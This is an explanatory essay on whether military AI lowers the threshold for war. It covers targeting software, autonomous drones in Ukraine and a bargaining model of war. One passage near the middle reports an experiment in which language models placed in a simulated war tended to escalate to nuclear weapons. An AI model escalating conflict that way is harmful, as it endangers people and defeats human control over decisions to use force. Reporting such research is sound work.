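# The argument that AI makes wars easier to start and harder to stop

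## What was argued in August 2026?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and steer weapons. Much of the debate about this concerns conduct in battle, such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible for its mistakes. The argument that AI makes wars easier to start and harder to stop is about the decision to fight at all. Roughly, the argument is that if AI makes force cheaper, faster and more remote from the people who order it, governments may use force sooner and then struggle to rein it in. This bears on just war theory, the tradition of moral thought on when people may fight a war and how they must fight it.

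The American magazine Foreign Policy published a version of the argument on 14 August 2026. Two news sites then summarised the article: the Ukrainian site Glavcom (Главком) on 17 August, in *Штучний інтелект ускладнив контроль над сучасними війнами* ("Artificial intelligence has complicated control over modern wars", 2026), and the Dutch site Welingelichte Kringen on 18 August, in *AI maakt oorlog makkelijker om te beginnen* (2026). Neither site names the authors, and both link to the same page. Both summaries begin with a priest who visited a Ukrainian drone unit near Zaporizhzhia during Holy Week and blessed an attack drone before it flew. That drone still needed a human operator, but both sites add that armies are working on models that will need one less or not at all.

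The Ukrainian and Dutch versions report the same article, so their agreement is good evidence of what it contained but not that it is right. On 25 August, a column by Dmitry Golubovsky in the Russian weekly Argumenty Nedeli, *«Справедливой» войны больше нет* (2026) ("There is no more 'just' war"), retold only two of the article's points, in order to attack them.

### The claims

Four claims make up the argument:

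1. Fewer casualties and lower costs make force more tempting to governments.
2. AI adds technical links between the people who decide on force and the killing itself, which distances them from it and weakens accountability.
3. War at machine speed takes away the time that judgment needs.
4. Just war theory therefore needs revision.

Neither summary includes all four. The reasoning about casualties and other losses comes from Welingelichte Kringen. Governments that go to war have always lost soldiers, political support, equipment and money. A country that attacks with drones, digital systems and remotely controlled weapons risks fewer casualties on its own side, and leaders who think they can strike precisely, quickly and without heavy losses may give up on diplomacy earlier. The technology thus lowers the threshold for force, meaning how strong a government's reasons must be before it decides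 to use armed force. Because the argument depends on what leaders believe, a mistaken belief that a strike will bring few losses would have the same effect as a correct one. The argument considers only the attacking side's losses and leaves out deaths among the enemy's soldiers and civilians.

Glavcom also reports that force becomes more likely, but gives a different reason. In its account, the cause is the growing number of technical links between the decision and the strike, a pattern that military AI is encouraging "on both sides of the Pacific". Technology and great-power rivalry together let those who profit from a conflict keep their distance from its consequences. Both explanations could hold, since a leader can be spared both the deaths of their own soldiers and the sight of what a strike does. Testing the first would mean checking whether governments use force more readily when their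 own soldiers are safe, while testing Glavcom's would mean checking whether people kill more readily through intermediaries.

Both summaries acknowledge that AI may make strikes more accurate, which is the usual case for using it. This doesn't defeat the argument, because accuracy affects the harm from each strike, while the threshold for using force affects how many strikes there are. For example, if better targeting halved the civilian deaths from each strike but governments ordered three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. These figures are hypothetical, and neither summary provides real ones.

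The Dutch version, in Welingelichte Kringen, covers accountability in more detail. In a traditional attack, a commander gives the order and a soldier carries it out. Welingelichte Kringen lists five parties who could be blamed when an autonomous weapon kills civilians: the soldier who activated the system, the commander who gave permission, the programmer, the company that supplied the software and the government that bought it. Glavcom describes a somewhat different failure, in which the blame falls on soldiers who merely trusted the equipment. A rule that spread responsibility more widely would help those soldiers but might make it harder to decide which of the five parties to blame.

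The summaries also say that machines lack human moral qualities. Glavcom reports that machines are incapable of mercy, which makes war a little more humane and helps prepare for a more durable peace. The Dutch text similarly says that an algorithm can recognise a pattern but has no compassion, doubt or moral restraint. Golubovsky objects to this line of argument in Argumenty Nedeli. He argues that talk of a dangerous distance between decision and violence erases the particular politician or commander who decides to bomb a city, and that most of the wars he regards as unjust came before military AI. His column is a polemic against the United States and its allies, and its choice of wars reflects that, but the objection is fair. Governments waged unjust wars without software, so the article needs to show that AI changes how often this happens, and examples of unjust wars that happened to involve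 AI would not show that.

The claim about speed appears only in Welingelichte Kringen. According to its summary, decisions about life and death need what the authors reportedly call a "moral time-space" (*morele tijdsruimte*), meaning time to weigh doubts, check information and consider possible civilian casualties. Pressure to decide at machine speed removes that time. The summary adds that faulty recognition software, bad intelligence or an automatic counter-reaction could cause escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, before diplomats and commanders could step in. This is a separate problem, since a rushed officer may approve a bad strike without widening the war, and two automated defences could set off a wider war even if every officer involved had hours to think.

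Only Glavcom reports a demand to revise just war theory, and it is a moderate one, to rethink the theory rather than abolish it. Welingelichte Kringen cites the classical rules as they stand, then gives practical conditions for using AI, such as a human's final say over lethal force. The first three claims are about what governments and soldiers will do, while this fourth one is about what moral theory should say. The first three don't establish the fourth, because a government that breaks a rule more often has not shown that the rule is wrong.

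### "Harder to control" and "harder to stop"

The claim that AI makes wars harder to stop is less well sourced than the claim that it makes them easier to start. Glavcom writes that wars are becoming easier to start and harder to *control*. "Harder to stop" comes from a headline in Welingelichte Kringen, and the article doesn't explain why a war fought with AI would last longer.

A war can escape its leaders' control and still end within a week, or last for years within limits that both sides observe. The Dutch passage on escalation and the Ukrainian one on mercy come closest to the headline, but escalation is about how large a war becomes, and the remark on mercy is about how well a peace holds once there is one. Neither provides the separate reason that the headline needs for expecting trouble with war termination, the process by which fighting ends through settlement, victory or exhaustion.

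Glavcom also ends its article with reminders of two of its earlier stories, which are easy to mistake for part of the article. One is about an experiment in which popular language models, placed in a simulated war, tended to escalate as far as nuclear weapons. The other is about Sir Richard Knighton, Britain's chief of defence staff, who was alarmed by the "gamification of killing" he saw at a Ukrainian headquarters, where drone operators earn points for hits.

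### Three kinds of system

"AI and autonomous weapons" covers machines that raise quite different problems, and the claims do not apply equally to all of them.

A remotely operated weapon has no crew on board, and a distant human selects its target. The drone that the priest blessed belongs here.

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, both selects and attacks targets without further human action. Glavcom mentions unmanned platforms that find and track targets by themselves, which Ukraine is testing against Russia's Shahed attack drones. These platforms don't meet the definition if a person must still order each attack. A blog post by the International Committee of the Red Cross, *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), published the day before the Foreign Policy article, uses the same two verbs when it argues against letting any machine select and attack people unless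 a human keeps meaningful control of it. But Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained in July that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means, even as the US Department of Defense pushes to put AI into its weapons.

A decision-support system is software that gives predictions, targets or options to a human who makes the final decision. It need not be attached to a weapon. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), AI now feeds into decisions about which target to choose, what kind of force to use and how much weight to give likely civilian harm. An earlier Foreign Policy article, *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), reports that the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to synthesise intelligence, help rank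 targets and assemble strike packages.

In decision support, unlike autonomy, a human makes the decision, but the human's part can be very small. Project Liberty asks in its newsletter who would answer for a wrongful death when an AI generates the target, a drone carries out the strike and the officer in between took less than 20 seconds to decide. *Can a Machine Fight a Just War?* (2026), an American opinion piece in The Patriot Post, imagines a missile that launches before a commander has fully reviewed the strike. By the definitions above, the officer in the first example is using decision support because a person did decide, but that doesn't mean the decision was a good one.

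These distinctions show how much of the argument is about AI. The claim about casualties hardly is, because an ordinary drone already keeps its distant pilot out of danger. The record of remotely operated weapons is therefore direct evidence on whether safer attackers attack more. The claim about speed depends on software that proposes targets quickly or attacks them unaided. It has little to do with ordinary drones, since a human still picks each target at a human pace. All three systems involve distance, but of different kinds. A drone pilot is physically far away, an officer with a target list relies on someone else's software, and a commander who releases an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will attack.

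### The criteria of a just war

Just war theory, which the authors want to revise, was already in the news. On 14 April Vice President J.D. Vance responded to Pope Leo XIV's condemnation of war by invoking a "more than 1000-year tradition" of just war thinking, according to Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War*. In May the pope published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which calls the theory "now outdated" but keeps a right to self-defence in the strictest sense; the national-security site War on the Rocks quotes the passage. Religion News Service notes in *Pope Leo begins to update just war theory* (2026) that Pius XII had spoken in similar terms during the Second World War. Defenders of the theory answered quickly, with the Patriot Post (2026) protesting that the tradition descending from Augustine exists to make war harder to justify. In *Just War Theory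 in a Changing World Order*, a lecture at the conservative Heritage Foundation, Stimson (2026) warned that abandoning the theory would mean surrender to "appetite" and "machinery", among other things.

The theory has two parts. Michael Groen, a retired US lieutenant general, explained them to Project Liberty as justice in the decision to go to war (*jus ad bellum*) and just conduct within it (*jus in bello*). Glavcom lists the article's conditions without dividing them. Below, they are sorted into the two parts and filled out from the wider tradition.

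*Jus ad bellum*, on the decision to go to war:

- Just cause: the war answers an act of aggression. Some versions, including the one in Argumenty Nedeli, also allow the defence of people whose human rights someone is violating.
- Legitimate authority: those who take the decision have the lawful power to take it.
- Right intention: they fight for the just cause and a just peace, and do not use the cause as a pretext.
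- Last resort: peaceful alternatives have failed.
- Reasonable prospect of success: the war has a real chance of achieving its just aim.
- Proportionality of the war: it does not cause greater evils than it prevents.

*Jus in bello*, on conduct within a war:

- Distinction, or noncombatant immunity: fighters never aim at civilians.
- Proportionality of the attack: the expected harm to civilians is not excessive for the military gain.
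- Necessity: fighters use no more force than a legitimate military aim requires.
- Precaution: they take extra steps to reduce the risk to civilians.

Proportionality appears in both parts, but it applies to a whole war in one and to a single attack in the other. Glavcom's wording, that force must be proportionate to the aim of the war, doesn't make clear which the authors meant.

The claim that governments are tempted to use force when it is easy bears mostly on the decision to go to war. A government that expects an easy strike may declare diplomacy exhausted too soon, which violates the principle of last resort, or overestimate its chances of success. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) examines the success criterion when AI enters the decision to use force. Proportionality, by contrast, can make such a war easier to justify. The attacker's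 dead soldiers count among the evils of a war, so a technology that keeps them alive can help a war pass a test it would otherwise have failed, even when the theory is applied correctly.

Speed is a greater problem for the rules on conduct in war, because distinction and proportionality both require someone to look at a particular target and judge. *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, a column in the Washington Examiner, describes a programme to score how likely a target is to be a civilian and whether the expected deaths are "worth it". The column accepts that such scores would reduce mistakes but argues that a human must still make the judgment.

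Neither list includes accountability. Glavcom reports that the authors think any system of norms needs it to survive, so the criteria cannot work without it. A strike could meet every criterion above even if nobody would have had to answer for it had it gone wrong.

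## What do armed forces already leave to machines?

The claim that AI puts technical links between the decision to use force and the killing is partly factual, so it can be checked against current wars. An attack has five steps: finding a possible target, identifying it, selecting it for attack, approving the strike and carrying it out. Decision-support systems do most of their work before a human approves the strike, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its particular target after that approval.

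### The steps of an attack

Finding targets means searching more imagery than analysts can look through. The US military does some of this searching with the Maven Smart System, owned by the software company Palantir. Maven uses image recognition to pick out possible targets from satellite pictures and radar, according to Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace.

Identifying military equipment largely means recognising shapes. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, can recognise 64 categories of Russian equipment. Militants are harder to identify, because they can look the same as civilians. Israel's Lavender system produced lists of people in Gaza whom it classified as possible junior members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and analysts then had to judge whether each person qualified as a target.

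Software also helps select targets. Maven recommends targets and ranks courses of action, and a second Israeli system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), picked out physical targets. In most drone attacks, though, an operator still selects the target on a screen.

Governments say they leave the approval of strikes to humans. In the US military, an officer reviews Maven's recommendation and decides whether to authorise the strike. Gerald Mako notes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" levels of human judgment over the use of force but leaves some doubt about what counts as appropriate.

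In Ukraine, both sides already use AI machine vision on a large scale to lock on to a target after an operator has chosen it, the Russian news outlet Meduza reports in *NYT* (2026). Ukraine's drones for intercepting Shaheds work this way. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in June that the operator watches the targets move, selects one and gives the command, after which the drone homes in by itself, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026).

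This last use adds little to the distance that worries the critics, because an operator still picks out the target and software only steers the final stretch. Cases are harder when software proposes so many targets that approval becomes a formality, or when no human sees the target at all.

### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

The best-known figures on Gaza come from the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, which reported that Lavender had at one point flagged as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Officially, an analyst checked each proposal and passed it to a more senior intelligence officer, who confirmed the strike. But according to Vision of Humanity's summary of the report, operators described themselves as a rubber stamp and often spent about 20 seconds checking only that the target was male.

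At that pace, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or a little over five working weeks. This is only an illustration, since Israel did not necessarily attack everyone who was flagged. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) recounts that Israeli intelligence sources also said the military tolerated significant civilian deaths in a single strike on a senior militant. Commanders set that tolerance, so software doesn't explain all the deaths that followed.

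The Israeli military disputed the reports in 2024. It denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts a human approves the strike, but the accounts differ on how much of a check that approval provided. The evidence for the 20-second figure is the word of people who did the work.

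For Iran, there are official statements, but they cover speed and include little about review. The United States and Israel began their attack on 28 February 2026, and the US military carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI was reducing "processes that used to take hours and sometimes days" to seconds. Moffett writes that Maven helped to generate more than 1,000 targets a day. He also writes that the campaign hit more targets in its first 100 hours than the US-led coalition against Islamic State had hit in over six months.

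Vision of Humanity concludes from the pace of the strikes that humans now approve most targeting decisions and no longer originate them. That may be true, but the strike count isn't enough to show it. Nine hundred strikes in 12 hours is one every 48 seconds, but many officers can review targets at the same time, so the figure can't be used to work out how long each review took. The opening hours of a planned war are also unrepresentative, because planners can prepare the targets long in advance. The comparison with Islamic State is weak for a similar reason, since a state has many more bases and other fixed sites to bomb than an insurgent group does.

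In those opening hours, a US attack on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that the military was using outdated data that still marked the school as part of a neighbouring military compound, although the two had been separate for years. Officials blamed the data and said the technology was not at fault, Moffett reports. They had an interest in protecting a system they rely on, but their explanation is plausible, since software that ranks targets from a database will pass on the database's errors. A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the strike was probably a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. If that is right, people failed to check the target adequately, whether or not AI had proposed it.

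In both wars, software processed the raw intelligence and an officer reviewed the output before a strike. The critics' premise holds for these campaigns if that review was too cursory to count as a decision. The testimony from Gaza supports the view that it was, but the public evidence for Iran is weaker.

### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded near people running for shelter and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. In August, The New York Times reported, based on Ukrainian forensic work, that no human had been steering the drone.

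The drone's operators had directed it to a particular petrol station. On the final stretch, an onboard system trained to recognise propane tanks was to select the exact target. According to The Insider, another Russian news outlet, the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded close by, without reaching a tank.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model that Russia normally flies by remote control. The investigators relied on several kinds of evidence:

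- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- Molniyas that had come down in the city carried cameras but had no antennas through which an operator could have steered them.
- They contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the chipmaker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs and denied selling it in Russia, but said that resellers offer it widely.
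- The computer's memory was not encrypted. Ukrainian experts found terrain images for navigation, and code that showed which kinds of object the system would recognise and attack.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. They don't show that it selected a target, because a drone without a radio could fly to a preprogrammed point. The argument that it selected one depends on the code. Meduza cautions that the newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Because that drone crashed short of the tanks, what it had selected, if it had selected anything yet, can't be determined from the explosion.

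Some of the supporting evidence predates the deaths. Three days earlier, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in the Kyiv Post article *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia was using an autonomous Molniya around the city. The day after the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, told Radio NV how such drones work. A neural network compares what the camera sees with the planned route, follows it to a set point and then looks for a target. The two reports are not fully independent, since Beskrestnov also supplied the picture of the drone for the Kyiv Post article, and all of the investigators were on one side of the war. But the reports are consistent with each other, and the Ukrainians could hardly have invented the earlier one to explain the deaths.

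Beskrestnov also explained that Russia would want this because Ukraine's jammers work by cutting the radio link between a drone and its operator or by blocking satellite navigation, so they can't stop a drone that uses neither. He said that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month and that the problem would become huge "if" Russia put AI on all of them, which implies that most still fly without it.

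Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, called the strike the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. Such drones had probably harmed civilians before. In April, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concluded that Russia had likely already used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat and was still developing it despite civilian casualties. This doesn't contradict Bondar, because casualties can include the wounded. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), which again relies on Beskrestnov, reports that Russia also sent V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May.

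The legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the operators "selected a target category, not a victim" (Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*). This slightly understates the humans' role, because they also selected the place, and people are likely to be at a petrol station in a city. The machine chose among the objects there and did the flying, which is what failed. A pilot with a camera feed might have steered around the building, or might have seen the people and turned away, though Russian pilots have also killed civilians with drones they were steering. The case is strong evidence for the premise on one point, that no human could intervene once the drone was in the air, but it doesn't show a machine picking out people to kill.

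### The test near Bakhmut

An earlier Ukrainian test comes closer to that. Around the middle of 2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten small drones towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and switched them to a "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without further human input. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that they were instructed to destroy everything they encountered and that they killed two Russian soldiers.

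Here the humans chose an area and the machines chose whom to attack in it, which left much more to the machines than a search for propane tanks at a known address. The evidence is also much thinner. The story became public only in June 2026, and it comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to the magazine New Scientist at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Several outlets have repeated the account, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the deaths as established, but they all rely on Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in the story. Mako points out that weapons without a data link may leave no video or operator's log, so outsiders may never be able to check what happened.

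Ukraine has not confirmed the test, and its official position is that it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. Mako reports that Ukraine also prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's description of interceptors that home in on Shaheds by themselves. According to Meduza, Fedorov has also said that Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, with no known deaths so far. A government can test a weapon without fielding it, so his statement doesn't strictly contradict the official position, but it makes Kokhanovskyy's story more believable.

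On this evidence, autonomous weapons have very probably killed people, but they remain a small part of the fighting. In most of the killing that AI assists in current wars, a human still selects or approves the target.

### AI in the decision to go to war

All of these systems choose or strike targets in wars that governments had already begun. The claim that AI makes wars easier to start concerns the earlier decision whether to go to war, which AI could also influence. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, call this a move from the battlefield to the "war-room" and describe two ways it could happen.

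Machines can help leaders who are weighing a war, for example by forecasting what an adversary will do. They can also carry out automated self-defence, in which a government in effect hands a machine the decision to go to war in certain situations. For example, a system might automatically answer a cyberattack with an act that amounts to starting a war, or autonomous vessels from two navies might react to each other until one opened fire.

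Very little use of AI in decisions to go to war is documented. Erskine and Miller say that AI already contributes indirectly, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse the information that leaders rely on. For more direct uses, they cite reported tests of software that predicts enemy attacks, including work by Silicon Valley contractors with US special forces. One of these reports is about a tool for predicting attacks by the Taliban, which the United States was already fighting, so even this example is partly about fighting a war rather than deciding whether to start one. They describe automated self-defence as possible but give no case in which it has happened.

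They nevertheless call a more direct role "imminent and inevitable", because AI is spreading through other kinds of decision, prediction is valuable to anyone weighing a war, and states fear falling behind their rivals. They also point out that in late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to make models available for US national security work through defence-industry partners, and that Palantir promised its partnership with Anthropic would help officials in their "decision-making processes". These are reasonable grounds for expecting the change, but the availability of a product is weak evidence that a president or cabinet has used it to decide on war. Moffett reports that the United States used Anthropic's Claude in its brief war against Venezuela at the start of 2026, but describes no role for the model in the decision to launch the war.

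Battlefield AI could influence the decision to go to war even if no one consults a machine about it. A campaign as fast as the one in Iran could lead governments to expect the next war to be quick and cheap.

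## Why would cheaper fighting make war more likely?

The idea that governments fight more readily when they sacrifice little by fighting long predates drones. In 1795 the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* that citizens will hesitate to start a war if the decision is theirs, because they would be "decreeing for themselves all the calamities of war". They would have to do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards. A ruler who treats the state as personal property gives up nothing, not even hunts and banquets, and so may start a war for trivial reasons.

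Kant's argument depends on who bears the burdens of a war as well as on how heavy they are. Remotely operated weapons remove one of the burdens he listed, the fighting, but leave the others. He also worried about state borrowing, which lets people put off paying for a war. He called it a "facility in making war" and wanted to forbid it. If he was right, remotely operated weapons should matter most in countries where citizens have a say in going to war, since an autocrat would not do the fighting himself.

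Kant leaves out the opposing country. A war hurts both countries, so even a government that expects to gain from one could gain more by getting the same result without fighting. Anyone who argues that cheaper fighting makes war more likely has to explain why the two sides don't settle instead.

### Why low cost is not enough

The political scientist James Fearon built a simple model around this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The resulting view, that war is a failure of bargaining, is now the one found in widely used textbooks, according to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025).

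Suppose states A and B dispute a good worth 1, such as a territory they could divide. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. War costs A an amount a and B an amount b, both in the same units as the good. On average, then, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A would rather settle than fight if it gets more than p − a, and B would rather settle if A gets less than p + b. The bargaining range is the set of settlements between those two limits, which both sides prefer to fighting.

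Fearon illustrates this with two people who must divide $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum, which makes fighting worth $30 to each of them. Both are therefore better off with any split that gives each more than $30. If fighting costs only $1, it is worth $49, and the range of such splits shrinks to those that give each person between $49 and $51. As long as fighting costs anything, some deal is better for both sides.

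If both sides know everything relevant, a low cost of fighting does not cause war by itself. This conclusion assumes that what they disagree over can be divided, that neither leader enjoys gambling, and that both are rational. Fearon thinks these assumptions are undemanding, and he points out that states can usually divide an awkward issue by adding money or other concessions to the deal.

Cheaper fighting narrows the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war. Erik Lin-Greenberg, who argues in a book on drones that they produce more but milder conflicts, concedes this, according to a review by Alnajar. But a narrow range is dangerous only if something stops the two sides from finding a settlement within it.

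### What uncertainty adds

Fearon's main candidate explanation for war is private information. B's leaders know roughly how much a war would hurt them and how much they care about the territory, while A's leaders have to guess. A can't find out by asking, because B would claim to be ready to fight whether or not that was true. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written that there was bound to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

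In Fearon's version of the game, A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. He solves it for a wide class of beliefs that A might hold about B's costs. In the simplest case, A believes b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum C. A knows p, a and C, but not b.

Write A's demand as p + t, so that t is how much A asks for beyond its average winnings from a war. Then:

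1. Accepting leaves B with 1 − p − t, and fighting gives it 1 − p − b. B therefore fights if b is less than t.
2. Since b is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to C, the probability of war is t/C.
3. A gets p − a if there is a war and p + t if there isn't. Its average payoff is (t/C)(p − a) + (1 − t/C)(p + t), which simplifies to p + t − t(t + a)/C.
4. Raising t helps A until the slope of this expression, 1 − (2t + a)/C, reaches zero. That happens at t = (C − a)/2.

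If a is below C, A's best demand is therefore p + (C − a)/2, and the probability of war is (1 − a/C)/2. If a is C or more, A's best demand is p, which B accepts, so there is no war.

If A demands more, it gains more when B accepts, but B is more likely to refuse. A's own cost of war, a, is part of what it loses when B refuses. When a falls, A loses less from a refusal, so it demands more and B refuses more often. Even at a = 0, the risk of refusal is only 50%, because A still does better when B gives in.

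The probability of winning, p, affects the demand but not the risk of war. Lake and Wan argue more generally that power determines who gains more from a settlement and has no effect on how likely war is. A weapon that makes A stronger should get A better terms if both sides understand it, whereas a weapon that makes war cheaper for A leads A to risk war.

### Whose costs fall?

Here are four cases with an even chance of victory (p = 0.5). The numbers are only illustrative.

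| Case | a | C | A's best demand | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Only A's cost falls | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.675 | about 44% |
| Both sides' costs fall | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 25% |
| Only the target's costs fall | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% |

The second row shows the situation that worries the critics. State A has automated forces and state B does not, so A expects to lose less in a war, and the risk of war rises by three quarters. Multiplying each side's average losses in a war by the chance of war gives its expected loss. A's falls from 5% of the good's value to about 2.2%, while B's rises from 1.25% to about 3.8%, so the total barely changes. In this example, automation mostly shifts expected losses from the attacker to the target, whose losses the critics' argument leaves out.

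Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, argue that the second row fits real disputes in which a strong state faces a weak one. They note that no pilot was a casualty in 568 US strikes with remotely operated drones between 2002 and 2015. When the opponent can bomb a state's cities, they argue, most of that state's losses come from such attacks. Sending machines to the front hardly reduces those losses, so *a* stays high in the model.

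The third row seems reassuring, because the risk returns to its original level if automation spreads to both sides. The fourth is better still. It suggests that purely defensive automation, such as Ukraine's interceptor drones, could prevent wars by making a target harder to hurt.

Both of those results, however, depend on the fact that lowering C from 0.4 to 0.1 changes two things. It makes war less costly for B, but it also makes A less uncertain about B's costs, and these changes have opposite effects on the risk of war. To separate them, suppose that b lies between 0.1 and 0.5. With a = 0.2, the same steps as before give a 12.5% risk of war. Lowering both ends of B's range by 0.1, so that b lies between 0 and 0.4, leaves A exactly as uncertain but doubles the risk to 25%. Lowering A's cost by 0.1 as well raises the risk to 37.5%.

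So a fall in A's cost raises the risk in either version, and the reassuring results for shared and defensive automation hold only if uncertainty shrinks along with the costs, which it sometimes would. For example, a missile shield that stops three quarters of whatever A fires cuts B's best-case and worst-case costs in the same proportion, as in the table's move from 0.4 to 0.1. But replacing a known number of soldiers with machines saves a fixed amount and leaves A just as uncertain about everything else.

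Polachek and Xiang's *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War in an Incomplete Information Game* (2008) finds that the trade two countries would lose by fighting makes war less likely, which reverses an earlier result by Gartzke and colleagues. Lost trade is a cost of war, so removing it should make war more likely. Malone and Spaniel's *High Valuations, Uncertainty, and War* (2021) shows that caring more about the stakes can make war less likely when a state is unsure of its opponent's material costs. This is because the model measures costs relative to the value of the prize. If the opponent cares twice as much about the territory, the range of its possible losses is half as wide in those units, which leaves the state less uncertain.

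A model in which states also choose how heavily to arm gives separate support for defence. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) find that states do best when defence has a large advantage, because attacking is hard and a small arsenal is enough to deter it. But it is hard to know which automation counts as defensive. A shield also protects a state that is planning an attack, and that state may be making the demands in its next dispute, with a low *a*.

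### Disagreement about who would win

So far A and B have agreed on p. They may not, and with new weapons they have more reason than usual to disagree.

In Fearon's $100 example, if each person is certain of winning, fighting looks worth $80 to both of them, and no split can give them $80 each. A deal is possible only if the gap between the two sides' estimates of A's chances is smaller than a + b. With a = b = 0.2, they could disagree by just under 40 percentage points and still find a settlement. With a = b = 0.05, a gap of 10 points eliminates the bargaining range. When the costs of war fall, less overconfidence is needed to prevent a settlement, even if both sides' costs fall equally.

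This seems to me the most worrying way military AI could lead to war, and it doesn't require one side to have a monopoly on the technology. Software is hard to count in satellite images. A state that showed a rival how good its targeting system was might also reveal how to defeat it.

Japan had a similar problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan knew more than Russia about the reformed Japanese army and about Russian weaknesses in the region. It could not prove what it knew without giving away its advantages, and just announcing it would not have convinced anyone.

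Perfectly rational leaders would treat a rival's stubbornness as a hint that the rival was stronger than they thought. Fearon writes that he knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis reasoned this way about military strength. He takes this as a sign that people's limited ability to reason through complex problems may matter more here than secret information. If so, better forecasting software could help, but only if the two governments' forecasts agreed and both governments trusted them.

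### What the model leaves out

Fearon treats each state as a single actor that bears the losses from its own wars. This leaves out Kant's argument, which is about leaders who enjoy a war's benefits while others suffer the losses. Fearon says in a footnote that such leaders are "very important empirically", but he sets them aside.

The model can roughly account for this if *a* stands for what A's leader loses by going to war. For Kant's ruler, who keeps hunting and banqueting during a war, *a* is close to zero, and the risk of war is near 50% whatever the army fights with. For an elected leader who would lose office over dead soldiers, *a* is higher, and drones can lower it. On this reading, military automation makes accountable governments behave more like unaccountable ones. It also means that a government can keep its threshold for force high by making war politically harder for leaders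 in some other way, such as requiring a difficult vote in the legislature or a war tax.

The model also takes a as given, when an enemy will try to raise it. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argues that opponents who find no soldiers to shoot at will turn to civilians, through bombing or terrorism. A leader who counts only the soldiers kept out of danger will therefore underestimate the cost of war and demand too much. (What low costs do to a war once it is under way is a different question.)

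The model also assumes that peace costs nothing. Kant thought that standing armies could make peace more oppressive than a short war, and so cause war themselves. Coe argues similarly in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* that some wars happen because peace would leave both sides worse off. Suppose that A and B are dividing something worth 1, that each must spend 0.1 on arms to keep the peace, and that a war would end the need for those arms. Peace then leaves 0.8 for them to share. If war costs each of them 0.2, fighting leaves only 0.6, so they should settle. If war costs each of them 0.05, fighting leaves 0.9, and no peaceful division can satisfy both. This is an exception to the claim that low cost alone never causes war. It would matter in an arms race where AI makes staying ready expensive and fighting cheap.

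Finally, Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states can't always commit to keeping an agreement. A country that expects its rival to pull ahead in automation may prefer to fight now, because it has no reason to trust a stronger rival to keep today's terms. Smaller expected losses make that choice easier, but the cause is the expected shift in power.

### Can cheap threats replace wars?

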